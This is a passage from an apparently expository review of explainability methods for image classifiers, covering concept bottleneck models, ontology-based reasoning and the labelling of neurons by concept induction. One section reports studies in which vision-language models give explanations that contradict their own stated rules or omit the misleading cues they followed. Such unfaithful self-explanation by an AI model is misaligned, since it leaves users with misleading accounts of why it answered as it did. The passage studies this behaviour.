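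Their remedy is a further penalty on the distance between a unit's value and a fixed target, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This penalizes a unit for giving different values to two winged classes. With the strictest penalty, the MPI3D model lost the information about position, and its accuracy fell to 25%. The penalty had little effect on the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10, where the units removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about unlisted attributes without it and 17.6% with it.

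Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that leakage is not always a fault. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be too inaccurate to use. Without the concept "scales", for instance, it may be unable to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it supplies the class information missing from the list and leaves each listed concept in a separate component that a user can correct. To encourage benign leakage, training also penalises class errors made when all the listed concepts have their true values.

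In the main experiment, a CUB model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with only the 22 concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting concepts raised the first model's accuracy further. For each species, the two label predictors shared an average of 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted units, about as many as two training runs of the concept-only model shared (4.45).

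This refutes the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. The comparison of weights is less convincing, because hundreds of small weights on unnamed units can together outweigh five large ones, and the 26 additional points of accuracy suggest that these units matter. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage also cannot fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. But that confuses the prediction with the true class. A hard model with too few concepts makes more mistakes, yet anyone can recalculate each of its answers from the listed values, which is impossible if 500 unnamed numbers also contribute. Leakage may therefore be acceptable in a tool that people use to get the right class, but it weakens the case that the model's concepts explain its predictions. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes an intermediate position, arguing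 that leakage about the class can be useful if developers control it, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

### Concepts from language models

Labelling every image with a hundred concepts is expensive, so newer versions automate the work. In the label-free model of Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), a language model writes the list of concepts. The method filters this list, then trains a concept layer on top of a fixed, existing network to reproduce CLIP's scores for how well each concept fits each image. Finally, it fits a sparse linear layer that predicts the class. Post hoc concept bottleneck models also keep the existing network fixed, but they may learn the concepts from a separate collection of labelled images.

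High accuracy is poor evidence that such a model uses its concepts. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones. With enough random directions, accuracy approached that of the original network, and models with named concepts did only slightly better than models of equal size with random directions. Random directions can work because enough random combinations of the activations preserve the information in them. For example, if the activations are (3, 1) and two arbitrary "concepts" are their sum, 4, and their difference, 2, the label predictor can recover both activations regardless of what the concepts are called.

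Schmalwasser and colleagues then used pictures of single objects that differ in shape, colour and texture, for which they knew every true concept. They call a concept layer faithful if its outputs match the true concepts as closely as possible, which is a narrower sense than faithfulness to everything the model computes. They compared a trained label predictor with a fixed one that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes:

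| How the model learned its concepts | Concepts right | Classes right, trained predictor | Classes right, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from the object detector Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

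None of the failures showed in the trained predictor's results. When the correct rule was applied to the detector's concepts, it did little better than guessing, which would get 3% of the classes right. Yet 85% of the detector's concepts were right, because most concepts are absent from any one picture and the detector's errors were often missed concepts that were present.

Random labelling errors did little harm because they average out in training, unlike systematic errors such as labelling a boat wherever there is water. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, for a linear concept layer, errors are harmless if they are uncorrelated with the network's activations, but the errors made by CLIP and the detector were correlated with those activations.

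A concept layer can also be unfaithful in this sense without leakage, so removing leakage would not repair a badly learned concept. The correct rule has zero leakage by definition, because it is fixed in advance and cannot use anything hidden in the concept values. Yet the concepts learned from very different images were often wrong. Conversely, the concepts learned from true labels were all correct, but the trained predictor still used leaked information.

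Some versions need no concept labels because they use the features of a sparse autoencoder and name them afterwards. Alshami and colleagues compared five models without concept labels and found that the image regions credited to a concept often looked different from one image to the next. Two measures of whether each concept had a single meaning gave conflicting results. One, based on a vision-language model's descriptions, scored all the models as mixing meanings, while a new measure based on image features scored their concepts as largely distinct. The team prefers the new measure because it agrees with earlier user studies.

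### Robots and Sudoku boards

Skirzyński and colleagues built artificial tasks in which they knew the rule linking concepts to classes, so they could trace failures to their causes. One task was to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, by body features such as foot shape. An ordinary network got 88% right. A standard bottleneck model with the right concepts got 84.5%, which rose to 92% when a perfect user corrected every uncertain concept.

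When CLIP labelled the concepts, correcting the predicted concepts to their true values reduced accuracy from 72% to 54%. To find out why, the team rounded the model's concept outputs to 0 or 1. This changed none of its yes-or-no answers about the concepts, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model had relied on the exact numbers, as in the example of the two winged classes.

A missing concept caused a different problem in another version, where the concept list named six specific foot types instead of the general shape. In that version, 40% of the test robots had foot types that were not in the training set. Even with every listed concept corrected, the standard model classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. Three designs that pass extra image information to the label predictor did not beat the ordinary network either. One of them encoded the shape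 of the new feet, but in a form that a predictor trained on the old types could not use reliably. This limits the case for benign leakage, because information that makes up for a missing concept in the training images may not do so in new kinds of image.

How much corrections help also depends on which mistakes the user makes. A simulated expert and a language model both answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain and the language model's only 11%. The language model did worse because its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

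In the second task, models checked handwritten Sudoku boards against 27 rules, one for each row, column and block, and could pass uncertain boards to a person. When 99% accuracy was required, an ordinary network could handle 3% of the boards on its own and a standard bottleneck model 80%. However, small errors add up, because if each rule check is independently wrong with probability ε, at least one is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − ε)²⁷, which is 24% for ε = 1% and 56% for ε = 3%. When the images were blurrier, the bottleneck model could handle only 59% of the boards.

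### Whether a "wing" unit responds to wings

If a bottleneck model uses hard concepts and has no other path to the class, the image can affect the class only through the listed concept values. But the value for "wing" may not depend on the wings. The encoder is trained to predict whether an image is labeled as containing a wing, and it can use anything that predicts this label, such as a beak, feathers or the sky. It can therefore learn shortcuts for concepts just as an ordinary classifier can learn them for classes.

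Margeloiu and colleagues examined concept units with post hoc methods in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) and found that the units did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Alshami and colleagues measured how much of each concept's saliency map fell on the labelled part. With Grad-CAM, the share was 26–40% on CUB and 6–7% on Pascal-Part, whose parts are small. Guided Grad-CAM gave 53–68% on CUB for the same models. These figures are hard to interpret because they depend on part size and the saliency method.

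Edited images provide stronger evidence, as they did for sparse autoencoders. Alshami and colleagues tested the CUB models on SUB, a set of generated bird pictures in which one attribute replaces another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28–34% of cases, which is below chance, although most of them had predicted at least 95% of the concepts correctly on ordinary photographs. The encoder probably recognises the species and outputs the attributes that go with it. A unit labelled "yellow wing" would then respond to species that normally have yellow wings, even if the wings were painted blue.

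## Explanation as reasoning over background knowledge

Even if a bottleneck model had a "yellow wing" unit that responded only to yellow wings, its output could show that a yellow wing and a black cap in a photograph both raised the score for "goldfinch" without explaining how these features relate to goldfinches. Readers supply that connection from what they know about birds. Researchers in knowledge representation want the system to supply it by reasoning over background knowledge, meaning facts and axioms about the domain that come from outside the classifier.

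### A small ontology

Such knowledge usually takes the form of an ontology, an explicit theory of the kinds of things in a domain and their relations. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, use a university as an example. Two of their axioms can be written as

Researcher ⊑ Person ⊓ ∃has.PhD

Professor ⊑ Researcher ⊓ ∃has.TenuredPosition

The symbol ⊑ means "every … is a …", ⊓ means "and", and ∃has.PhD is the class of things that have at least one PhD. Under the axioms, every researcher is a person with a PhD, and every professor is a researcher with a tenured position. The facts are that Bob is a researcher, Mike is a professor, the two collaborate, and Mike supervises Bob. The facts don't include Mike's qualifications, but a program can derive that he has a PhD, because he is a professor and therefore a researcher. Under another axiom,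 two people cannot supervise each other, so Bob does not supervise Mike.

The notation comes from description logics, which are restricted forms of first-order logic. They are decidable, meaning a program can always determine in finite time whether a conclusion follows.

Background knowledge can also shorten an explanation. In an example adapted from *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (Sarker, Xie and colleagues, 2017), a network's behaviour fits two rules: an image with an oak and a bench is a park, and so is an image with a maple and a bench. Given the axioms that oaks and maples are trees, the two rules can be combined into one, "an image with a tree and a bench is a park". The new rule is easier to read, but it also covers other trees, such as birches. Only a test on images with a birch and a bench would show whether the network classifies them as parks.

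### From symbols to a line of reasoning

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, sort systems by what they offer the user:

- In an opaque system, the user cannot see how inputs lead to outputs, or gains no insight from looking.
- In an interpretable system, the user can study and understand the mathematics that leads from input to output.
- A comprehensible system emits symbols along with its output, usually words or pictures, that help the user relate the two.
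- A truly explainable system also produces a line of reasoning that leads from understandable features of the input to the decision.

A system can be interpretable, comprehensible, both or neither. One that emits words may still be opaque inside. Doran and colleagues count decision trees as interpretable and visualisations of hidden units as comprehensible. Applying their definitions to other explanations gives the following table:

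| System | Can the user follow the mechanism? | Does it emit symbols? | Does it supply the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a heatmap | No | Yes, a picture | No |
| Network with concept labels for its units | No | Yes, words | No |
| Small decision tree | Yes | Only if its features have names | It gives the steps but no reasons for them |
| Bottleneck model | Only from concepts to class | Yes, words | No |

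The entry for the tree reflects their view that rules show how a system reaches a decision but not why. A tree may include a test for whether an image contains a lathe but no information about how lathes relate to factories.

Doran and colleagues argue that symbols and formulas do not contain the reasoning that connects them to a decision, so users have to supply that reasoning to explain the decision. Users reason from their own background knowledge, which differs from person to person, so two people may explain the same decision differently from the same symbols. Doran and colleagues consider this dangerous and therefore argue for the fourth kind of system, which derives the explanation itself using a knowledge base and a reasoning engine.

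They illustrate this with a picture of a factory, for which a system emits the names of objects. The user has to work out that the objects belong together because factories often contain them. Suppose that the classifier's answer is "factory", that the emitted labels are "lathe" and "conveyor belt", and that the knowledge base has three axioms:

1. Every lathe is a shaping machine.
2. Every conveyor belt is a transport machine.
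3. Every place that contains a shaping machine and a transport machine is a factory.

The first axiom and the label "lathe" imply that the place contains a shaping machine. The second axiom and the label "conveyor belt" imply that it contains a transport machine. The third axiom then implies that the place is a factory. Every user now gets the same argument and can check each step.

The third axiom is false, however, since a museum of technology may contain both machines. Most things people photograph are hard to define without exceptions. It is safer to say that every factory contains machines, but then "factory" no longer follows from the labels, which are only what one would expect to see if the place were a factory.

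People can still disagree about the reasoning engine's conclusions because they can disagree about the axioms it uses. Sarker and colleagues used SUMO, a general ontology of about 25,000 terms, to describe what distinguishes warehouses from workrooms. One answer was that warehouses contain neither furniture nor industrial supplies. This is true of a warehouse full of shelves only because SUMO does not class shelves as furniture.

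Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, argue that an explanation must serve the asker's purpose and enable them to act in a more informed way, so no single answer will suit all users. Their example is the question of why a car is red. "Because it reflects light of a certain wavelength" is a good answer in a physics lesson, but someone who knows that the owner dislikes red may need to hear that the dealer had no other colour. This weakens the case for giving everyone the same line of reasoning. Differences in what users know are a reason to adapt the explanation to them, as well as a reason not to leave the reasoning to them.

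### Three roles for ontologies

Confalonieri and Guizzardi assign ontologies three roles in explanation. The first, reference modelling, is to provide a shared vocabulary for describing systems and their explanations. The second, common-sense reasoning, is to add what follows from a concept. If an ontology classifies something as an event, for example, a program can infer that it unfolds over time and has at least one participant. The third role, knowledge refinement and complexity management, is to make an explanation more detailed or more general. (Refinement includes tracing a statement to its truthmakers, the things in the world that make it true.)

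Their example of the third role is a program that predicts heart attacks. A doctor reads that a patient has an 89% risk because of asymptomatic chest pain and an "upsloping peak segment". The example's ontology defines high blood pressure as these two findings together and counts 89% as high, so the patient reads that the risk is high because of high blood pressure. This explanation is easy to compute and easier to understand than the doctor's. But it depends on the ontology's definition, and it could be false because doctors establish high blood pressure by measuring it, and the two findings are not equivalent to it.

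In a later version of their paper, *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explanations for Neuro-symbolic AI*, Confalonieri and Guizzardi name an obstacle to each role. Researchers have to agree on what a reference model should contain. They have to match the data in a statistical model to the concepts in an ontology, which requires human supervision. And they have to adapt existing techniques for simplifying ontologies to the needs of explanation.

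### The parts of an explanation

Reference modelling has produced ontologies of explanation itself. *An Ontology Design Pattern to Define Explanations* (Tiddi, d'Aquin and Motta, 2015) surveys six disciplines, from philosophy to linguistics, and finds a common structure in which an explanation links a later event to the earlier event that explains it. The explanation also has a condition (a situation that both events share) and a theory (the general principle that connects them).

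Their own program, Dedalo, shows why the situation matters. It looks for explanations of patterns in data, such as why people search for the actor Daniel Radcliffe only at certain times. Searches peak when Harry Potter films are released, but some peaks also coincide with the under-20 football World Cup. Dedalo searches public databases for a link and finds that Radcliffe plays Harry Potter, but finds nothing connecting him to the football. It does not supply the theory, which is that people take an interest in actors when their films come out.

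Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation Ontology*, object that this pattern is hard to apply without knowing how a system produced each part. They extend it to computer-generated explanations with three groups of attributes. User attributes include the person's question, situation and existing knowledge. System attributes include the recommendation, the method that produced it and the knowledge available to the system. Interface attributes are those the user can see or set on the screen.

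Their ontology also defines nine types of explanation by what each requires, and a later version has 15. A case-based explanation, for instance, needs a similar earlier case that already has an explanation. A designer can use these requirements to find out which types a system can provide. According to Confalonieri and Guizzardi, however, such ontologies have so far been used mainly in academia.

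The pattern is ambiguous when applied to an image classifier. The later event is the output "factory", the earlier one might be the detection of a lathe, and the situation is this network processing this photograph. But the theory could be either an axiom about factories or the rule that the network's weights implement. Chari and colleagues' logical definition of a contextual explanation does not resolve this ambiguity, because it requires a recommendation and some knowledge about the situation but does not require that this knowledge influenced the recommendation.

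### Justifying a label without explaining the classifier

If the theory consists of axioms about the world, a reasoning engine can give a sound argument for a label that the network reached in a different way. Suppose an object detector finds a mane, hooves and a saddle in one of the tagged horse photographs. With suitable axioms about horses, an engine could prove that the animal is a horse. Every statement in the proof might be true even though the classifier had responded to the source tag. The proof would justify the label without explaining the classifier, and it would lead a reader to expect the classifier to label an untagged horse correctly.

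The first experiments by Sarker and colleagues had this weakness. They took three images of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor ones from ADE20K, a collection whose scenes and objects people have labelled. They treated the scene labels as if a trained network had produced them, and linked the object labels to SUMO. A program then searched for class expressions that were true only of the outdoor images, a technique now known as concept induction. It returned ten, including "contains a window", "contains a road" and "contains no ceiling".

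All ten descriptions separate the six images, but they imply different answers for new ones, such as an indoor warehouse with a window. The experiment did not involve a network, so it could not show which description, if any, matched a network's behaviour. Sarker and colleagues presented it only as a test of feasibility. In another of their tests, the description of markets was "contains a sentient agent". One of the warehouse pictures also showed a man driving a forklift, but the annotators had not labelled him. The description depended on those labels, and a network processing the pixels might well have responded to the man.

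One reply is that users sometimes want a justification. Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2023), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, found that the literature is unclear about whether explanations should help people understand the model or help them act in the domain where they use it. A doctor deciding on treatment may care more about whether the evidence supports a diagnosis than about how the network arrived at it. A reasoning engine could also help expose errors, since a label that does not follow from the observed facts may be wrong. This is a good defence of using the engine as a second opinion, but the engine's argument is about the patient rather than the network, so it does not help someone who wants to know whether the network will work at another hospital.

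Another reply is to take the symbols from the network's own activations. Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe a method that trains a small "mapping network" for each concept in an ontology, which takes the activations of certain layers and returns the probability that the concept applies. A reasoner can then start from what the classifier's layers contain instead of human labels. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, likewise regard concepts as the natural link between learning and reasoning, because a reasoning system can use the concepts that researchers find in a network.

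This rules out explanations that make no use of the network, but it does not fully answer the objection. A successful mapping network shows that a concept can be decoded from the classifier, but the classifier may not use that concept. Even if it uses both "lathe" and "conveyor belt", it might label an image "factory" when it detects either, whereas the axiom requires both. An experimenter could test this by suppressing the activations for "lathe". If the label remains, the network did not follow the reasoning given in the explanation.

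A stricter solution is to extract the logic from the classifier itself. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) describes networks that predict a class from concept values and yield a short logical formula for how they do so. The formula describes a mapping the network has learned rather than a textbook definition of the class. For photographs, however, a separate network must first turn the pixels into concept values, and the formula does not cover that step. If that network's "lathe" output responds to workshop lighting, the concept will still appear in the formula as "lathe".

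When researchers can't inspect a classifier's internals, they can still compare a logical explanation with the classifier's outputs. *The Role of Ontologies and Knowledge in Explainable AI*, an editorial by Confalonieri, Kutz and colleagues, describes two projects that do this. One searches for rules, written in the vocabulary of a database of facts, that reproduce a black-box classifier's behaviour, and gives guarantees about those rules. The other looks for a formula that separates the images a classifier accepts from those it rejects. Often no exact formula exists, so that project also defines the best approximation. An explanation that matches the outputs is useful, but it may not describe how the classifier works, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

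Besold and Uckelman offer a standard for judging these replies. An explanation must communicate effectively, be sufficiently accurate and sufficiently true, and satisfy the asker's wish to know. They do not demand perfect truth, since simplified models of the atom have explained a great deal, but they leave open how much truth is enough. The proof about the horse might communicate well and satisfy the reader completely, but it fails as an account of the classifier because it is wrong about what determines what the classifier will do next.

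### Reasons that vision-language models give

Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text, already produce something that looks like the line of reasoning Doran and colleagues wanted. When asked why the person in a picture is a doctor, such a model may cite the white coat and the stethoscope. The objection to the proof about the horse applies here too, because these reasons may support the answer even if the model didn't use them to reach it.

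*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) tests such reasons by editing the image. The program prompts a model for an answer and an explanation, identifies the visual feature that the explanation cites, and uses an image editor to change it, for example by replacing a stethoscope with headphones. It then repeats the original question. A language model awards one point if the new answer fits the edit and one if the new explanation reflects it. The final score is the product of the two, so an example counts only if both are right.

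On 120 pairs of images and questions, the average score ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the explanations failed a large share of the tests. The exact scores depend on which language model chooses the edits and judges the replies, and Gemini's score fell to 0.555 when a different model did both. A failure is ambiguous if the image contains more than one sufficient cue. A model that still answers "doctor" after the edit may have relied on the stethoscope before the edit and on the coat afterwards.

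Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, avoided much of this ambiguity by having models give a rule and then apply it. They coloured in part of a line drawing and asked models what colour the object was and what percentage of its pixels must be a given colour for the object to count as that colour. A model that gives a threshold of 50% should call an apple red if at least half of it is red, and white otherwise. This is a tiny ontology with one axiom and one fact, so anyone can work out what answer follows.

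The models often gave answers that contradicted their own rules. GPT-5-mini did so in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a typical colour. In one case, it set a threshold of 50%, noted that the apple was mostly white, and answered "red". Four of the five models sometimes named a colour for such objects when the drawing contained none. At matched amounts of colour, the models followed their rules 5 to 32 percentage points more often for abstract shapes. This suggests that knowledge of the objects' usual colours overrode the rules.

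Nemitz and colleagues gave a similar task to 173 people, who set average thresholds of 52% to 60% but in practice switched at about half those values. Judged by their stated thresholds, people also did badly when around half the object was coloured. The researchers still call them faithful, because people are known to overestimate how much of a picture a colour covers, and their answers were consistent once the threshold was adjusted. That judgement is generous, and three of the models also overestimated coverage. But overestimation does not excuse GPT-5-mini, whose estimates were close to the true values. Unlike the models, people treated apples and abstract shapes alike.

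A model's explanation may also omit the real reason for its answer. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues to pictures of coloured polygons, using marks on the image or a written hint to suggest a wrong answer. Their main comparison used 50 scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had got right without any cue. With the marks alone, the model chose the suggested wrong answer in 44 scenes, and its explanation did not mention the marks in 40 of those. When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model was wrong in 49 scenes, but its explanation mentioned at least one cue in all but six of those.

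The explanations became more open while the answers became worse. Two other models out of four showed the same pattern on this task. The comparison shows that a model can name a misleading cue and follow it anyway. It does not show that mentioning a cue causes errors, because the second condition had a stronger push towards the wrong answer and a cue that was easier to mention. Explicitly asking for the evidence and any cues had a similar result in 40 matched scenes. Endorsed wrong answers with no cue mentioned in the explanation fell from six to zero, but the model still gave the endorsed wrong answer in 39 scenes.

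Some of the more open explanations were also incomplete. Of the 49 wrong answers with both cues present, 35 came with an explanation that mentioned only the written hint. Someone who trusted those explanations and deleted the hint would leave the marks in place, and the marks alone had misled the model in 44 of the 50 scenes.

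## Describing neurons in the terms of an ontology

An ordinary image classifier outputs only class scores, so any reasons for its answers have to come from analyzing the network. One option is to describe its hidden units in the terms of an ontology. Sarker and colleagues searched for descriptions that were true only of outdoor warehouses, using human labels to identify the outdoor images. Researchers can run the same kind of search on a hidden unit by grouping the images by its activation instead of by human labels.

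### Searching for a class expression

Concept induction takes a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples, and an ontology K that includes facts about every example. It looks for a class expression E such that

K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P, and K ⊭ E(n) for every n in N.

The symbol ⊨ means "implies", so the ontology must imply that each positive example fits the description and must not imply this for any negative one. Often no expression separates the sets perfectly. The search program then ranks candidates by a score such as coverage, the share of examples that an expression puts on the right side:

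coverage(E) = (|{p ∈ P : K ⊨ E(p)}| + |{n ∈ N : K ⊭ E(n)}|) / |P ∪ N|

Suppose four images activate a unit (the positive images) and six do not (the negative images). Annotators listed a bus in two of the positive images, a taxi in the other two, and a bus in one negative image. "Contains a bus" applies to two positive images and correctly excludes five negative ones, so its coverage is 7/10. If the ontology includes the axioms that buses and taxis are vehicles, "contains a vehicle" applies to all four positive images and correctly excludes five negative ones, so its coverage is 9/10. The axioms make it possible to find a description that no annotator wrote.

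The score has two weaknesses. If the annotators overlooked a bus in an image, the image counts as one without a bus. Coverage also adds positive and negative examples together, so the larger set dominates. With 10 positive and 990 negative images, a description that fits no image has a coverage of 0.99.

### The crosswalk unit

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, used concept induction to name the units of a scene classifier. The classifier sorts photographs into ten classes, including bathroom, kitchen, skyscraper and street, and classified 86.5% of its validation images correctly. Its last hidden layer is fully connected and has 64 units. The researchers ran 1,370 annotated images through the network and found each unit's maximum activation. Images that reached at least 80% of that maximum became the unit's positive examples, and those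 at or below 20% became its negative examples. For background knowledge, they used a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia and linked each annotated object to the class of the same name. They did not use the annotations to train the network.

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes one unit with a maximum activation of 10.90, which put its cut-offs at 8.72 and 2.18. The best description was "cross walk", with a coverage of 0.994. To test it, the team searched Google Images for crosswalks and ran 186 of the results through the network. The unit was active for 165 of them (88.7%), but for only 28.9% of the images found by searching for other units' labels. On another 47 crosswalk images, its average activation was 4.17,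 compared with 0.67 on other images.

Both papers define "active" in this test as reaching 80% of the maximum, but the average activation they report is too low for that definition. The unit was active for 43 of the 47 images. If each of the 43 had reached the threshold of 8.72, the average across all 47 would have been at least 8.0. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) lists nearly the same percentages under "activation above zero", which is probably what the test measured. If so, the 88.7% means that most crosswalk images activated the unit at least slightly.

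The result also fits other names. Several other images that activated the unit showed different parts of roads, and some showed bushes. The third-best description included "bushes", and 48% of the images found with that description activated the unit. When the team gave GPT-4 the lists of objects in positive and negative images, it proposed "street scene" for the same unit. That label did slightly better than "cross walk" on street pictures, 92.1% of which activated the unit. It did about as well as "cross walk" on other pictures, 29.9% of which activated the unit. Since "street" is one of the ten classes, the unit may detect evidence for streets in general, including crosswalks. Pictures of crosswalks without streets, or of streets without crosswalks, would help to decide between the names.

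To infer from the unit's activity that a photograph contains a crosswalk, one also needs to know how common crosswalks are. If 50 of 1,000 photographs show one, the unit will be active for about 44 of those and about 275 of the other 950, so only about one in seven of the photographs that activate it will show a crosswalk.

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler tried to address such false alarms by giving each label an "error margin", the share of images without the concept that activate the unit beyond a given threshold. For "buffet", the margin was 12.4% at a threshold of 20% of the maximum activation. They take this to mean that a detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. That would be true only if about half or more of all images showed a buffet, because the margin does not account for how common the concept is.

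Higher thresholds reduce false alarms. Only 6.8% of the web images for other labels activated the crosswalk unit beyond 20% of its maximum, and 1.5% beyond 40%. But on photographs from ADE20K, the collection used to build the classifier, the rates were 16.4% and 9.8%. Dalal and colleagues conclude from all their labels together that the web estimates hold or improve on these photographs, but the estimates for the crosswalk unit do not, perhaps because ADE20K contains more street scenes than web searches for labels such as "teapot" and "wardrobe" return.

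### Twenty confirmed labels for 64 units

The 2024 study counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the images found by searching for it activated the unit. The researchers then used the remaining search results for a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether activations tend to be higher in one group of images than in another. They applied the same tests to labels from CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match units to words, and from GPT-4.

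| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Of these, units that passed the statistical test | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Different labels among the confirmed ones | 19 | 5 | 14 |

Dalal and colleagues prefer concept induction because it produced the most varied labels, although GPT-4 named more units. One of GPT-4's two failures looks like a misprint, since the published z-score of −2.4 corresponds to a p-value of 0.016, not the 0.164 in the paper. But many of GPT-4's labels, such as "bathroom" and "kitchen", repeat the classes that the network was trained to recognise, so even if they are correct, they reveal little about how the network recognises those classes.

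The test cannot show that the more specific labels are better. Concept induction labelled one unit "shower stall and cistern", and all the images found with that label activated it, compared with 53% of other images. GPT-4 labelled the same unit "bathroom", and 99% of the images found with that label activated it, compared with 48% of others. Most pictures of shower stalls show bathrooms, so a unit that responds to bathrooms in general will pass the test with either label.

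The team also argues that concept induction is itself explainable, because it reaches its labels by logical deduction and not through another opaque network. Anyone can check why a description has a certain coverage, but this only explains how the label was chosen and does not make it true of the unit. The published descriptions also make little visible use of logic. Each is a single class name or two names joined by "and", and most are as specific as "soap dish" or "fire hydrant". *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026), a later article by the team, reports that people found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand.

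Of the 44 units without a confirmed label, 14 were not active for any image. The other 30 had labels with coverage above 0.96 that still failed on new images. The label "fire hydrant" had a coverage of 0.990, but only 5.7% of hydrant pictures activated the unit, compared with 13.2% of other pictures. "Paper towels and jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of its 87 pictures activated the unit. One would expect this if the negative examples, which were the larger set, dominated the score.

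The layer still carried information about some of these objects. A linear classifier trained on all 64 activations recognised fire hydrants with 92.5% accuracy on new images, even though the unit named after them does not detect them. When a label fails, the unit may respond to something outside the vocabulary, or it may contribute to several concepts, so that no single name fits it.

The confirmation rule does not account for how often a unit is active for other images. A unit labelled "central reservation" was active for 95.5% of its target images and 85.0% of the rest, so almost any label would have been confirmed for it. A unit labelled "fire escape" was active for 61.1% of its target images and 18.3% of the rest. It failed, although its activity was much better evidence for its label. The statistical test compares the two groups, but a small difference can pass if it is reliable. Dalal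 and colleagues call the 80% and 20% activation cut-offs their "best guess".

The number of tests is a lesser problem. If all 20 confirmed labels had been meaningless, about one would have passed at the 5% level by chance. Dividing the significance threshold by 20, a common correction, would remove two of the 19 successes, "slope" and "footboard and chain". The other 17 have p-values below 0.00001. The difference in activation is real for nearly all the confirmed units, but the label may not be the right description of it.

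*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) repeated the experiment with another network and another collection of scenes, SUN2012, and found similar results. It confirmed labels for 32 of 64 units, and 29 passed the statistical test. One unit again received the label "crosswalk". Six units shared the label "snowy mountain", which is also one of the classifier's ten classes, so this label has the same problem as GPT-4's "bathroom". Another unit was labelled "broccoli and cheese", though it may respond to food in general or to the kitchens where people photograph food.

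Several units together can be more informative than one. In the error-margin study, three units associated with skyscrapers were each active for 52% to 70% of pictures without a skyscraper. All three were active for only 29% of those pictures, but for 95% of pictures with a skyscraper. Requiring a fourth unit to be active too reduced false alarms to 13%, but it also reduced the share of skyscraper pictures detected to 81%.

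### Textures and edges in plant photographs

Object names are of little use for the earlier layers, or for backgrounds that contain no objects. In their November 2026 study of agricultural photographs, Dalal and colleagues replaced them with measures of texture, edges and shape. They cut five small patches from each photograph, one from each corner and one from the centre. Most of the patches showed little or nothing of the plant. The ontology divided each measure into intervals, so a typical description might be "images with a certain filter response between 0.105 and 0.150". Such a description is more exact than an object name like "cross walk", but hard to picture.

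The study covered five image collections, four network designs and three depths in each network. At each depth, the researchers selected 50 units whose activations varied widely and were correlated with the network's confidence. They searched for descriptions using 70% of the images and tested them on the rest. They counted a pair of unit and feature family as validated if activations were significantly higher for images that fitted the description and Cliff's delta was at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random image that fits the description has a higher activation than a random image that doesn't, minus the probability of the reverse. Without ties, a delta of 0.33 means that the image that fits has the higher activation in about two out of three comparisons.

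Of 105,000 combinations, 48,013 were tested and 13,164 of those (27.4%) passed. If no description were right, about 2,400 tests would still pass by chance, so chance cannot explain most of the successes. The 27.4% excludes combinations for which the search found no usable description, and one unit can appear in several combinations, so this figure is not the share of units that the method explains.

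The average validation rate fell from 40.2% at middle layers to 26.9% at later layers and 12.0% at deep layers. Some of this decline reflects the choice of tests. Edge measures and Gabor filters, which detect stripes of a given width and direction, had the highest rates (64.5% and 60.9%), but the researchers tested them only at middle layers because they let a language model decide which measures suited which layers. Still, the rate for Tamura texture measures, which they tested at all three depths, also fell, from 55.2% to 33.6%. A plausible reason is that deep units respond to combinations that texture terms cannot describe.

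One might expect networks that depend heavily on backgrounds to have more units that match background textures. To measure this dependence, or context bias, the researchers used the networks' accuracy on the patches, minus the accuracy of random guessing:

| Image collection | Patch accuracy above guessing (percentage points) | Validated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 | 22.0% |
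| Cassava | 13.6 | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 | 40.5% |
| Oxford flowers | 0.7 | 28.0% |

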